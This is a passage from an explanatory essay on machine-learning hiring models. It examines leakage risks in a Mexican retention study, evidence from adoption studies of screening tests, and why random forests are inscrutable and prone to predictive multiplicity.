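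They compared five model families: logistic regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees (each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), neural networks, and polynomial support vector machines, which fit a curved boundary between employees who stay and those who leave. The random forest had the highest AUC at every firm, 0.032 to 0.045 above the runner-up. The boosted trees, neural networks, and support vector machines all had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88.

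Even the forests' settings came from an automatic search. These settings include how many trees a forest has, how many features it considers at each split, and the minimum size of its final groups. The researchers set limits, for instance between 500 and 3,000 trees, but did not pick the exact values. The search tried combinations and kept the best. Firm A's final forest has 547 trees and considers 3 features at each split, Firm B's has 2,469 trees and considers 16, and Firm C's has 808 trees and considers 29.

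One of the many settings tried may do well on the test fold by luck, so the researchers ran a second, nested check. They set aside a third of the hires, searched for settings using only the other two thirds, and then scored the third they had set aside. The AUCs were 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914, almost the same as before, so lucky settings don't explain the result.

A model with a high AUC ranks hires well, but its percentages can still be wrong. When the researchers sorted each firm's hires into ten groups by predicted retention, the predictions were off by 6 to 9 percentage points on average. They then fitted a second formula to the forest's errors to rescale its scores, which cut the average error to between 4 and 6 points. An employer who sees "71 percent" in such a system is therefore reading a forest's score that a second formula has adjusted.

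### Why is the gap so large?

The forests beat logistic regression by 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 at the three firms. In the 243 comparisons by Couronné and colleagues, the average advantage was 0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.088 across datasets, so the advantages at all three firms are about three standard deviations or more above that average. Couronné and colleagues used forests with default settings, but that explains very little of the gap, because automatic tuning raised the AUC by only about 0.01 on the 67 biomedical datasets where they tried it.

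The forests' AUCs are surprisingly high even without the comparison. If people's true chances of staying were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a model that gave each person's chance exactly would have an AUC of 0.83, because luck would still affect who stayed. All three forests scored higher than that. If the figures mean what they appear to mean, 42 answers about rules and teamwork are enough to predict most of who stays over the next three months, and bad supervisors, better offers and sick children make little difference.

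The researchers' explanation is that retention depends on the answers through interactions and curves that logistic regression can't represent. With a curve, for example, people who answer "agree" might stay longer than those who answer either "disagree" or "strongly agree". This explanation fits the good performance of every flexible family of models. It also fits the finding that very little of the information in the answers is additive. In a logistic model of all three firms together, adding the firm's identity raised a standard measure of fit by 0.052, while adding the seven composite scores raised it by 0.002.

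Plain logistic regression is also a weak baseline. Levy and O'Malley object that researchers often compare a bare statistical model with machine learning methods that have a powerful built-in search. They propose extracting likely interactions from a forest and adding them to the logistic regression as extra features. If the Mexican gap comes from interactions between pairs of answers, that procedure should close much of it, and people could then read the interactions one at a time. The working paper doesn't report such a model.

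The other possible explanations involve leakage, which can also happen when records in the training and test folds are connected. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 fields. One case looks similar to the Mexican result: several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. The advantage practically vanished when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset on customers who leave a phone company, describes leakage as the methods literature's leading explanation for implausibly accurate results on tabular data.

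None of this shows that the Mexican study has a leak, and the researchers guarded against some common ones. They filled gaps and rescaled the answers using only the training folds. They also don't describe creating artificial records to balance stayers and leavers. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) demonstrates that doing this before splitting the data puts near-copies of test records into the training data. But information can also leak in other ways.

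The researchers split the data by application, so the same person may appear in more than one fold. Turnover is high in these jobs, and some people presumably leave, come back and fill in the questionnaire again, or appear twice because of a clerical error. If one record is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a forest can predict the test outcome from the matching training record. This matters especially for these forests because their settings let the trees split until the final groups held only one or two people.

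Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured how much this can make a forest look more accurate than it is. The forest used data from phones carried by 30 people to tell whether each person was walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. When they split the records at random, so that each person's records were in both the training and test data, the error was about 2 percent. When they put all of a person's records in either the training or the test data, the error ranged from 27 percent with two people to about 7 percent with thirty.

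Exact repeats in the Mexican data might inflate the AUCs somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Suppose a forest does no better than logistic regression on new people but gets every record with a twin in the training data exactly right. About 43 percent of Firm A's test records and 55 percent of Firm C's would need such a twin to produce the reported AUCs. A twin also has a one-in-three chance of landing in the same test fold, where it doesn't help the forest. If each duplicated record had only one twin, about two thirds of Firm A's records and over four fifths of Firm C's would therefore have to be duplicated, which anyone who sorted the table would notice.

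Near-identical answers from different people are harder to rule out. New hires coached by the same recruiter, or friends who start together and copy from one another, may answer alike and also leave together. But people who answer alike and have different outcomes make prediction harder, and there could be many of them, since about three quarters of the platform's later applicants scored above 0.75 out of 1 on the safety questions.

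The models didn't receive the site or the hiring date, but the answers might reveal them. If the form tends to be filled in differently at each site, a combination of answers could identify the site, and the forest could learn the site's turnover instead of anything about the individual. If two sites were the same size and one kept 85 percent of its hires while the other kept 15 percent, identifying the site would be enough for an AUC of 0.85.

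Ordinary sites rarely differ that much, but hiring periods might. Shop staff hired for Christmas on contracts that end in January would nearly all count as leavers. An employer could still use a model that recognised such staff the following December, but the model wouldn't be identifying reliable people.

Developers can check this by holding out whole sites, or by training on earlier hires and testing on later ones. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, recommends splits that account for such connections between records, and warns that randomly splitting data collected over time gives the model information from the future. Nested cross-validation doesn't solve this by itself, because, as *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) explains, the estimate remains too optimistic if the outer folds, which are set aside for the final test, ignore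 the groups that records belong to.

The working paper gives two accounts of when people filled in the questionnaire. An appendix says that applicants answer it when they apply, but the introduction says that the platform gives it to new employees who have already been through the firm's existing hiring process. The difference is harmless if everyone answered before their first shift. But if some people answered after a week or two in the job, those who already hated it might have answered questions about commitment and emotional control differently. The model would then partly measure their experience of the job, which real applicants don't have yet.

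The paper's other tests address different questions. The researchers tried each firm's model on the other firms' hires, where it did no better than chance. They also retrained the models on random halves of each firm's data and shuffled the firm labels to see whether the differences between firms could be accidental. They report no test that keeps repeat applicants together, holds out sites or separates earlier hires from later ones. You would expect the models to fail at other firms whether firms need different people or the answers reveal something local, so that result doesn't settle the matter. Retraining on halves lowered the AUCs to between 0.79 and 0.85, which could happen because the forest had fewer examples to learn from or because it had fewer near-copies to match.

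For now, the study is good evidence that additive models miss something in these records, but weaker evidence that what they miss is a fact about the applicants. It is a working paper, and journal reviewers may ask for the missing tests. These would be easy to run, at least if the platform kept applicant identifiers, sites and hiring dates.

### What people did decide

Raghavan and colleagues treat a vendor's choice of data and of prediction target as decisions that bring their own risks. In the Mexican case, nobody decided which answers should count in an applicant's favour, or by how much, but the platform, its clients and the researchers between them decided:

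- to ask these 42 questions, grouped into seven traits, and add up the answers to each group;
- to leave out age, gender and education;
- to predict whether someone stays more than 90 days, and to count everyone who leaves sooner as the same kind of failure, whatever the reason;
- which hires had complete enough records to include;
- to train one model per firm;
- which five model families to compare, and that logistic regression would get no interaction terms;
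- to judge the models by AUC;
- how far the search for settings could range and when it should stop;
- to split the data at random by application, balancing only the share of leavers in each fold;
- to correct the final percentages with a second formula.

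## Whether the scores predict work and retention

When a vendor tells the warehouse employer that its scores "work", it means at least that, among people the employer has already hired, those with higher scores stayed longer. Anyone can check this against old records that the vendor kept out of training. The vendor may also mean that the employer will get better people by using the scores. Old records can't settle this, because managers may already have been choosing the same people, so someone has to compare hires made with the scores to hires made without them. Or the vendor may mean that the scores beat the alternatives, such as a manager's judgement or a short formula. To test that, the scores and the alternative have to rank the same people.

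A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it gives high scores mostly to applicants whom a current employee recommended, and managers already hire nearly all of those applicants. The scores will predict who stays, but using them will hardly change who gets hired.

### Predicting outcomes for people already hired

Personnel psychologists call the link between a score and a later job outcome *criterion validity*. They usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly twenty studies published in leading journals since 2016. The models in those studies predicted outcomes including supervisors' ratings of call-centre staff and the turnover and performance of warehouse workers.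 Campion, who co-wrote some of these studies, finds the correlations comparable to those of mental ability tests, which are about 0.20 before statistical correction and 0.40 after.

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for 4 percent of the variation in performance. If half of all hires succeed and the scores follow a bell curve, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. Under the same assumptions, the Mexican forests' AUCs of 0.86 to 0.92 would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Values that high are another reason the missing leakage tests are needed.

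The gap between 0.20 and 0.40 comes partly from noise in supervisors' ratings and partly from the people who are missing from the data. An employer that hires by score has few low scorers on its payroll, so the relationship looks weaker among its employees than it is among applicants:

r among hires = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among hires divided by the spread among applicants. If the employer hires only the top fifth, u is about 0.47, and a correlation of 0.40 among applicants shrinks to 0.20 among hires. Psychologists run the formula backwards to estimate the applicants' correlation from the hires' data. This correction for selective labels assumes that the pattern among hires continues in a straight line down to the applicants who weren't hired.

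Machine learning can also help at an earlier stage, by turning text into measures that a simple model can use. Sajjadiani and colleagues used it to convert the Minneapolis teachers' descriptions of past jobs, and their stated reasons for leaving them, into a few named measures: how relevant the applicant's experience was, how long she tended to stay, whether employers had dismissed her, and whether she had moved to escape bad jobs or to reach better ones. Relevant experience and a history of moving towards better jobs were associated with good outcomes, while a history of escaping bad jobs was associated with poor ones.

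The researchers report that their model did better than the district's selection method on performance and turnover. But they had outcomes for only about one applicant in seven, so the comparison depends on how they corrected for the missing outcomes.

### What happened when employers adopted the scores

The retail chain installed its kiosks store by store over a year, which let Autor and Scarborough measure their effect. They compared the change in a store's hires after its kiosk arrived with the change over the same months at stores still waiting for one. The comparison removes seasonal swings, which affect both kinds of store, and permanent differences between stores.

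The median hire at this chain stayed 99 days. Hires who had taken the test stayed 8.8 days longer on average than those who hadn't. The difference rose to 18.8 days when the researchers compared hires within the same store, because stores with high turnover hire more often and so supplied a disproportionate share of the tested hires. Allowing for different trends in each state raised it to 22.1 days, or about 12 percent of the average stay.

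The researchers also found no sign that turnover was already improving in the four months before each kiosk arrived, as it might have been at the stores that got kiosks first. Workers hired in a kiosk's first month stayed about 12 days longer than the store's norm, and later hires stayed 17 to 25 days longer.

Autor and Scarborough couldn't match individual test scores to individual lengths of stay in their main sample, so they showed that hires improved when stores began using the kiosks, but not directly that high scorers stayed longer. They did find that even before testing began, workers stayed longer at stores whose applicants later scored higher. The kiosk's report also suggested interview questions and flagged criminal records, so the scores may not explain all of the improvement. Psychologists had already chosen the traits the test measured, so the study is evidence about computer-scored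 testing more than about rules learned from outcomes.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that bought the same online questionnaire to test applicants for one type of job. The vendor didn't let them name the job, but it was similar to data entry or call-centre work. The vendor had matched earlier applicants' answers to their later performance and used the links it found to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and the data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began.

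Testing lengthened the average stay by just over 25 percent when the researchers allowed for people still in the job. Among finished stays alone, the gain was about 14 percent, close to the retail chain's gain. The chance of lasting six months rose by 6 percentage points and the chance of lasting a year by 7.5. Length of stay also followed the expected colour order, with green hires staying 12 days longer than yellow hires, who stayed 18 days longer than red hires.

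Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for 62,427 people at six of the firms, and it hardly differed between those rated green, yellow and red. The estimated effect of testing on output was positive but small, and could easily be due to chance. These figures leave out anyone who quit during training, so they would not show any benefit from screening out hopeless trainees. Still, the study is good evidence that testing improved retention and offers almost none that it made workers faster. The firms had also chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, so other employers might gain less.

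### Managers against the score

Managers at the 15 firms could ignore the colours, and many did. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and passed over the other. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The manager has passed over four greens for the yellow, making four exceptions. Hiring both reds over the other eight applicants would have made 16, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 25 percent. The average across managers in the study was 22 percent.

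Managers who overruled the score more often made worse hires, though we would expect better ones if they were acting on something the score had missed. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, or about ten percentage points, their hires stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with those of managers at the same site who had similar applicants.

The researchers also looked at people whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 percent longer, a difference that may be noise.

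The study was observational, and its data don't include job offers, so they can't distinguish a manager whose green applicants all turned her down from one who never called them. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes refusals a less likely explanation. Exceptions weren't associated with higher output per hour either, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting lower retention to get faster workers. But these managers didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work involved no teamwork, so managers choosing their own teams might do better.

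*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment with a hiring model at a large company. The model was trained to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass the company's interviews, not how well they would work or how long they would stay. The experiment let the model override human screeners at random, and the interviewers didn't know who had picked whom. Applicants whom only the model chose were 14 percent more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the screeners chose. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

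At this company, a model that predicted interview success also identified better workers. That result depends on how good the interviews are. In *Hiring as Exploration*, a similar model's scores had no clear link to later job ratings.

The comparison is less favorable in police hiring. In *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning*, Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues (2016) used records of 1,949 officers whom Philadelphia hired between 1991 and 1998. They trained boosted trees to predict several kinds of later trouble from what the department knew at application, including past dismissals, arrests and lie-detector results. They then compared the model with the department's ranking of the same recruits. Four results from their appendix appear here.

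| | Complaint of physical abuse | Complaint of verbal abuse | Shooting | Internal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officers | 17% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Department's riskiest tenth | 13.8% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Model's riskiest tenth | 22.4% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 17.3% |
| Department's AUC | 0.583 | 0.552 | 0.588 | 0.555 |
| Model's AUC | 0.562 | 0.607 | 0.635 | 0.544 |

Both the model's and the department's AUCs are poor, and the department's were higher on three of the eight outcomes that Chalfin and colleagues tested. But an AUC covers the whole ranking, and a department that wants to avoid its worst recruits cares mainly about the riskiest end, where the model did better on all eight outcomes. The riskiest tenth of each ranking has only about 195 officers, so most of the separate differences could be luck, but the combined difference is too large for that.

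Even so, about 180 of the 195 officers whom the model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting had no shootings on record. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the riskiest tenth with officers from the middle of the ranking, and shootings fell by 4.8 percent (plausible range 0.2 to 8.8 percent). The replacements already worked for the department, so the simulation doesn't show whether the department should have hired different applicants. It would probably have had to offer higher wages to find them.

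The records also don't distinguish justified from unjustified shootings, or show how much crime an officer prevented. Chalfin and colleagues call this kind of gap *omitted payoff bias*, which can make a model that predicts one outcome look better than a person who was weighing several. If the department's ranking was partly meant to find energetic officers, comparing it with the model on misconduct alone is unfair.

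### Short formulas and small samples

A model that beats a manager may still be no better than a much simpler calculation. Chalfin and colleagues also studied teachers, but the decision was whom to keep after a trial period, so the model could use two years of classroom results. They write that very little at the time of hiring predicts who will teach well, which seems to conflict with the later Minneapolis findings. Replacing the lowest-ranked tenth with average teachers raised maths scores by 0.0167 standard deviations across all pupils when the model did the ranking, and by 0.0095 when school principals did. However, using a formula based on each teacher's results in the previous two years produced a gain within 0.0010 of the model's, a difference that could be due to chance.

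The winning model was itself fairly simple. It was a *lasso*, which is a weighted sum of features with a charge for using large weights:

total loss = prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

The b's are the weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty on them. A feature has to reduce the error by more than the penalty its weight adds, so most weights end up at zero. On data from 865 maths teachers and 922 English teachers, the lasso and a similar penalised model predicted better than random forests and boosted trees.

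Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, seem to suggest the opposite. In their overview, machine learning is most likely to improve on regression when there are few people per variable, and the gain may be small in large samples. Both can be right, because "machine learning" includes the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights. If an employer has 400 hires and 100 features, many of the weights in an ordinary regression will reflect chance, and a penalty helps a lot. A forest can also find interactions, but it usually needs more data before this improves its predictions. An employer with a few hundred records should therefore try a penalised weighted sum before buying a model nobody can interpret.

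Cowgill's experiment complicates this advice a little. He could recover between 70 and 90 percent of the productivity benefit with a weighted sum of a few variables. But he got those weights by approximating the complicated model, and he thinks finding them may have been impossible without building that model first.

Most of these results are old, and later evidence supports some better than others. The retention gain has held up best, because it appeared again in the 15-firm study, at other companies using a test that had learned from outcomes. Campion's 2025 review supports the claim that learned scores predict about as well as established tests. Campion considers it likely but unconfirmed that they would predict much better by measuring things no test had measured before. The two 2026 studies of hire-level records had very different results, with the Mexican forests predicting far above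 the usual range and the insurance agents' behavioural score close to guessing.

### Prediction without a cause

The adoption studies measured the effect of using a test, not whether any particular answer causes someone to stay. Evolv found that people who had installed Chrome or Firefox kept their jobs longer. That finding is useful for prediction if it also holds among new applicants, even though installing Chrome on employees' home computers wouldn't be expected to reduce turnover.

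Some decisions require only a forecast. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain but not on why. Choosing among applicants is partly like this, because the employer selects people without trying to change them.

But employers are often tempted to use the predictions to decide what to change. If living nearby predicts staying, the warehouse might consider running a free bus for people who live far away. The bus will help if the journey wears people out, but not if the people who live nearby stay because they have children at the local school. Both explanations could produce the same 5,000 rows, so a model trained on those rows can't distinguish between them.

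People can measure how well a model predicts without understanding it. Calculating an AUC requires only a list of scores and a list of outcomes, not the rule that produced the scores. A model can therefore do well on every accuracy test even if its builders don't know why it works or which circumstances it depends on. That becomes a problem when those circumstances change.

### Why accuracy fades

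Suppose the warehouse employer tests its model before using it and finds a correlation of 0.40, then finds 0.20 a year later. The model may have worsened less than that drop suggests, or not at all. If the employer now hires only the top fifth of scorers, the formula given earlier predicts the same drop even when the model is as good as before. To find out whether the model has worsened, the employer would have to hire a few applicants regardless of their scores, including some it expects to lose.

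Other declines are real, and Campion lists changing data among the technical problems that can reduce validity over time. The job may change. If the warehouse raises its wages, people like Omar, who left for better pay, will stay, and the answers that used to identify them will stop predicting departures. New scanners might make speed matter less and patience matter more.

The applicants may change too. When a nearby factory closes, its former workers apply, and a model trained mostly on people in their first jobs has little data on applicants like them. Retraining helps, but the new data cover only people who passed the old model's screening.

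Applicants also learn what employers want to hear. Anyone who read Technology Review's account of Xerox's test could claim to belong to just one social network, and the answer would then partly measure whether applicants had read about the test. Unicru dropped questions that no longer predicted anything, but by then unreliable answers had already affected applicants' scores. A forest that depends on odd combinations of 42 answers is harder to cheat because even the vendor couldn't say which combination would score well.

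Language models may remove that protection, because applicants don't need to know the rule if they all use the same kind of assistant. Suppose a questionnaire has an AUC of 0.70 when people answer for themselves. Then half of the applicants start using an assistant that gives everyone the same answers, and those answers happen to get the top score. If using the assistant is unrelated to whether someone stays, the AUC falls to 0.55. The result is worse for an employer that hires only the top fifth, because everyone it hires will have used the assistant, and the scores can't help it choose among applicants who gave the same answers.

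Real AI assistants won't give identical answers, and the employer can supervise the test. AI assistants are a bigger problem for written material. The Minneapolis teachers applied between 2007 and 2013, according to the University of Minnesota, so they had to explain in their own words why they had left their last job. An applicant today can ask an AI assistant for an explanation that makes them sound like they were moving to a better job.

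Campion worries that language models will make unsupervised remote tests easy to cheat on and fill every written answer with generated text. He considers the effect on validity, and how to prevent it, open research questions. An employer with a 90-day target would not see the damage in its data until three months after the first bad hires, and would keep choosing people the same way until then.

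## Why the builders cannot read the rule they have trained

If the warehouse model starts choosing the wrong people, the employer will want to know what sort of applicant it has been favouring. The programmer can see the code and the table of past hires. If the model is a random forest, she can open any tree and see how it splits people, for example by separating those who answered 3 or lower to question 17 from everyone else. She can follow the branches to an end point and see that 60 percent of the past hires there stayed. She can also enter any set of answers, including one that no applicant has ever given, and get its score in under a second.

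But she can't answer the employer's question, and she couldn't predict a new applicant's score without running the model. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that to understand a model, a person must at minimum be able to work out in her head what score a set of answers will produce, or at least whether changing one answer will raise or lower it. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are too numerous and tangled for that.

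*How the Machine "Thinks"*, published by Jenna Burrell in 2016, lists three reasons people may not understand a model: companies keep their models secret, most people can't read code, and some models are too large and complicated for anyone to follow. The first two can stop an applicant from finding out how a hiring model works, but they aren't special to machine learning, since a company can also refuse to say how its managers choose people. The programmer has full access to the model and can read code, so her difficulty comes from the model's scale and form.

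### A forest with about 145,000 end points

In *Learning about Markets from Models*, the Harvard researchers trained a forest of 547 trees for Firm A, a consumer goods company, using data on 1,682 hires. They don't say how many end points, or final groups of people, each tree has, so the following figures are estimates. The resampling leaves about 1,063 different people in each tree's sample. If each end point holds four of them on average, which is a guess, each tree has about 266 end points and the forest has about 145,000. The forest could have at most about 580,000, if each end point held only one person.

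Reading the forest would take ten working weeks at ten seconds per end point. The forest for Firm B, the coffee chain, would have about 1.2 million end points on the same guess.

A programmer who spent ten weeks reading the end points would have 145,000 separate facts and no summary. She could instead trace one applicant's score, but the applicant lands in one end point per tree, so she would have to follow 547 routes. Even in a perfectly balanced tree with 266 end points, each route takes about eight yes/no questions, so the trace would contain more than 4,000 questions and their answers. It would be a complete and correct account of how the forest reached the score, but it would be useless because the answer to a single question might raise the applicant's score in 200 of the trees and lower it in 150 others.

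### When one answer changes what another means

A long model can still be readable. A weighted sum of 10,000 features is tedious to read, but each feature has the same weight for every applicant.

The Mexican questionnaire has 42 questions with five possible answers each, so there are 5⁴² (about 2 × 10²⁹) ways to fill it in. Just five of the questions allow 3,125 combinations, nearly twice the number of hires at Firm A. Applicants use only a small fraction of the possible combinations because many answer alike, but the forest can score any of them.

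A logistic regression on the 42 answers needs only 43 numbers. In the forest, the effect of changing the answer to question 17 from a 3 to a 4 can depend on the other 41 answers, which have about 5 × 10²⁸ possible combinations. In the earlier example of 80 hires, a yes to B was a good sign only together with a yes to A. A route through eight questions can combine eight conditions in this way, and the forest averages the results of hundreds of such routes for each applicant.

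Selbst and Barocas list four properties that make a model easier to follow. In a linear model, equal changes in a feature have equal effects. In a monotonic model, increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. In a continuous model, small changes never cause sudden jumps. A model with few features is also easier to follow than one with many, because people can't picture a graph with more than three dimensions. A forest of this kind need not have any of these properties. Its score might stay level as an answer goes from 1 to 3, jump at 4 and fall at 5, and the pattern might reverse for someone who answered question 30 differently.

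Interactions also make it hard to find the source of a problem. Pauline Kim, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that programmers may be unable to identify which variable in an algorithm is producing a discriminatory effect. Sometimes no single variable is. Take the decision tree from the 80 hires, and suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply:

| Answered yes to | Men | Women | Tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
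| Neither | 50 | 0 | 80% |
| Both | 50 | 0 | 70% |
| A only | 0 | 50 | 20% |
| B only | 0 | 50 | 30% |

Half the men and half the women said yes to A, and the same is true of B, so a programmer who checked the questions one at a time would find no difference between the sexes. But the average score is 75 percent for men and 25 percent for women, and any cut-off between 30 and 70 percent would reject every woman and accept every man. Real answers won't divide this neatly. The programmer could find the combination by hand with only two questions, but that would be much harder with the forest's 42.

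Neural networks are harder to read than forests, where each split at least tests the answer to a question that somebody wrote. A network combines the original features into new numbers, then combines those again, and the intermediate numbers usually don't correspond to anything with a name. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, an article on discrimination law by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, describes hiring tools built with many-layered networks as "effectively opaque even to the developer", including a developer who knows every input and the target.

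### Readable rules that make no sense

Programmers can also read a rule without understanding why it works. Evolv found that people who used Chrome or Firefox stayed longer in their jobs. A programmer could tell a rejected applicant exactly how much her browser had counted against her, but not why a browser should matter. Selbst and Barocas call such rules *nonintuitive* rather than "counterintuitive" because people have no expectations about browsers and call-centre work for the result to contradict.

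The Mexican data contain a similar puzzle. The researchers estimated how retention changes with an applicant's score for emotional control, holding the answers on the other six traits fixed. A higher score generally went with staying longer at Firm C, the clothing chain, but with leaving sooner at the coffee chain. For applicants with middling scores, the effect of the same increase on retention was 8 to 10 percentage points lower at the coffee chain. It's easy to invent explanations, such as that calm baristas get better offers from customers or that the calm ones were students who left when term began, but it would be just as easy to invent explanations for the opposite result.

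Selbst and Barocas don't think it would help much to require that models use only causes and not mere correlations, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. What a person does may depend on mood, sleep and food as well as on rational choice. They add that people want explanations so that they can judge whether the rule is sound and fair, and being able to predict its output isn't enough for that.

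An employer who doesn't know why a pattern holds also can't tell when to stop relying on it. If browser choice predicted retention because people who install software tend to solve problems for themselves, the pattern would weaken once computers came with Chrome already installed. If it predicted retention because those people were younger, the employer would have a legal problem.

### Knowledge spread over several companies

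Other people can explain some of what the programmer can't. Suppose the warehouse ended the contracts of 60 temporary workers on one Friday in June. A payroll clerk remembers this, but the programmer, who works for a vendor in another city, sees only that 60 people left before day 90. If most of them came through one agency that coached them on the questionnaire, the model will learn to mark down people who answer the way that agency's workers did. The programmer can find this pattern but has never met the clerk who could explain it.

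Such divisions are normal. In the Mexican case, the platform wrote the questions and each employer's personnel department recorded who still worked there after 90 days. Scherer and colleagues note that a vendor may train an algorithm on data about employees of several companies. They add that it is "hardly a given" that a developer knows all of the input variables.

This cause of opacity is the easiest to fix. If the clerk and the programmer met, they could explain the June leavers, and with good notes the next programmer wouldn't have to ask again. A rule with 145,000 end points would still be too long to read.

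### Many rules fit the same records

Even a programmer who could keep every tree in a random forest in mind couldn't say why the employer has that particular forest, because many others would have predicted about as well.

Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, run the usual checks and both be satisfied, although their models imply different explanations of the data. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) contrasts statisticians who try to describe the process behind the data with those who only try to predict its results. The Rashomon effect is a problem for the first group because the usual checks may not show which model describes the process correctly.

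Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. If each predicts 80 out of 100 hires correctly, they may make the same 20 mistakes and agree about everyone. But if they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 40 of the 100. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model to the other.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models can also make the same prediction for every person while implying different reasons for it. This can happen even in a plain weighted sum. The Mexican models received the six answers on each trait and also their total. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on each of the six answers leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Yet one version suggests that the trait as a whole matters, and the other that the separate questions do. Both versions fit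 the data equally well, so the software picks one by a technical convention, such as dropping one of the seven numbers.

The settings of the Mexican forests were also partly accidental. For Firm A, the automatic search originally chose 547 trees and 3 features per split. When the researchers repeated the search on three different subsets, each containing two-thirds of the firm's records, it chose between 1,432 and 2,974 trees and between 3 and 22 features per split. Accuracy hardly changed.

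### Half the records, a different ranking

*Learning about Markets from Models* tests how much a firm's model depends on which people happened to be in its records. The researchers randomly split each firm's hires into two halves, trained a separate model on each half, and had both models rank the 172,242 later applications to all three firms. They repeated this 100 times for each firm.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
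|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of the half-data models | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between their rankings | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.38 to 0.45 mean that the two models rank about 63 to 66 percent of pairs of applicants in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only about 40 percent of the applicants in one model's top fifth would also be in the other's. An employer that interviews the top fifth would therefore call mostly different people depending on which half of its past hires it used to train the model.

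The researchers ran this test as a benchmark for the differences between firms, and models trained on two halves of a single firm agree far more than models trained on different firms. The test needs careful interpretation as evidence about multiplicity, because the two models learned from different people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, distinguishes disagreement among equally accurate models from disagreement caused by changes in the training data. The Mexican test mixes the two. Retraining a forest on identical data with new random draws would change the ranking much less, because averaging hundreds of trees removes most of that randomness.

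The employer would also train on all of its records, not half. Psychologists have a formula for how much more reliable a test becomes when its length doubles, and applying it here would raise the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.62. The formula was made for tests, not forests, so this is only a rough estimate of how well two models trained on full-sized sets of hires would agree, and they would still disagree about many applicants.

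Models that predict the same outcome this well ought to agree more than these do. If the forests trained on all the records capture most of the predictive information in the answers, two half-data models with these AUCs should correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 when ranking people like those in their training data. Perhaps the answers contain much more information than any of the forests captured. Perhaps the later applicants, who were trying to get a job, answered differently from the people in the training data. Or the accuracy figures may be too high, for the reasons discussed earlier. Near-copies of a record would improve a model's accuracy on the test portion of its own half, but not its ranking of new people. The low agreement is one more reason to run the missing leakage tests.

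On another firm's hires, the models had AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.51. The firms' rankings of the 172,242 applications had slightly negative correlations with one another, averaging −0.08. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the firm labels 500 times, so that each model learned from a mixture of all three workforces. The average correlation was then 0.26, and no shuffle produced one as low as −0.08. The models had learned patterns specific to each firm's records, so a programmer who says that her model has found "reliable workers" is claiming too much.

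### When an applicant asks "why me?"

Suppose an applicant to Firm A scores just below the cut-off and asks why. The programmer could show her more than 4,000 yes/no questions with the answers that apply to her, and could correctly tell her that a forest trained on these 1,682 people gives a low score to someone with those answers. But the applicant probably wants to know what is wrong with her as a candidate, and the half-data test suggests that her score depends partly on which past hires the forest was trained on. She might have got an interview if it had been trained on a different set from the same firm.

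Lending has the same problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses a borrower whom one model rejects but an equally accurate one would approve, which gives her grounds to question whether the decision was fair. The paper calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier work by Black, Raghavan and Solon. The lender can defend using an accurate model, but accuracy doesn't explain why it used the one that rejects her. She can also get a different decision if the lender retrains its model, even if nothing about her has changed.

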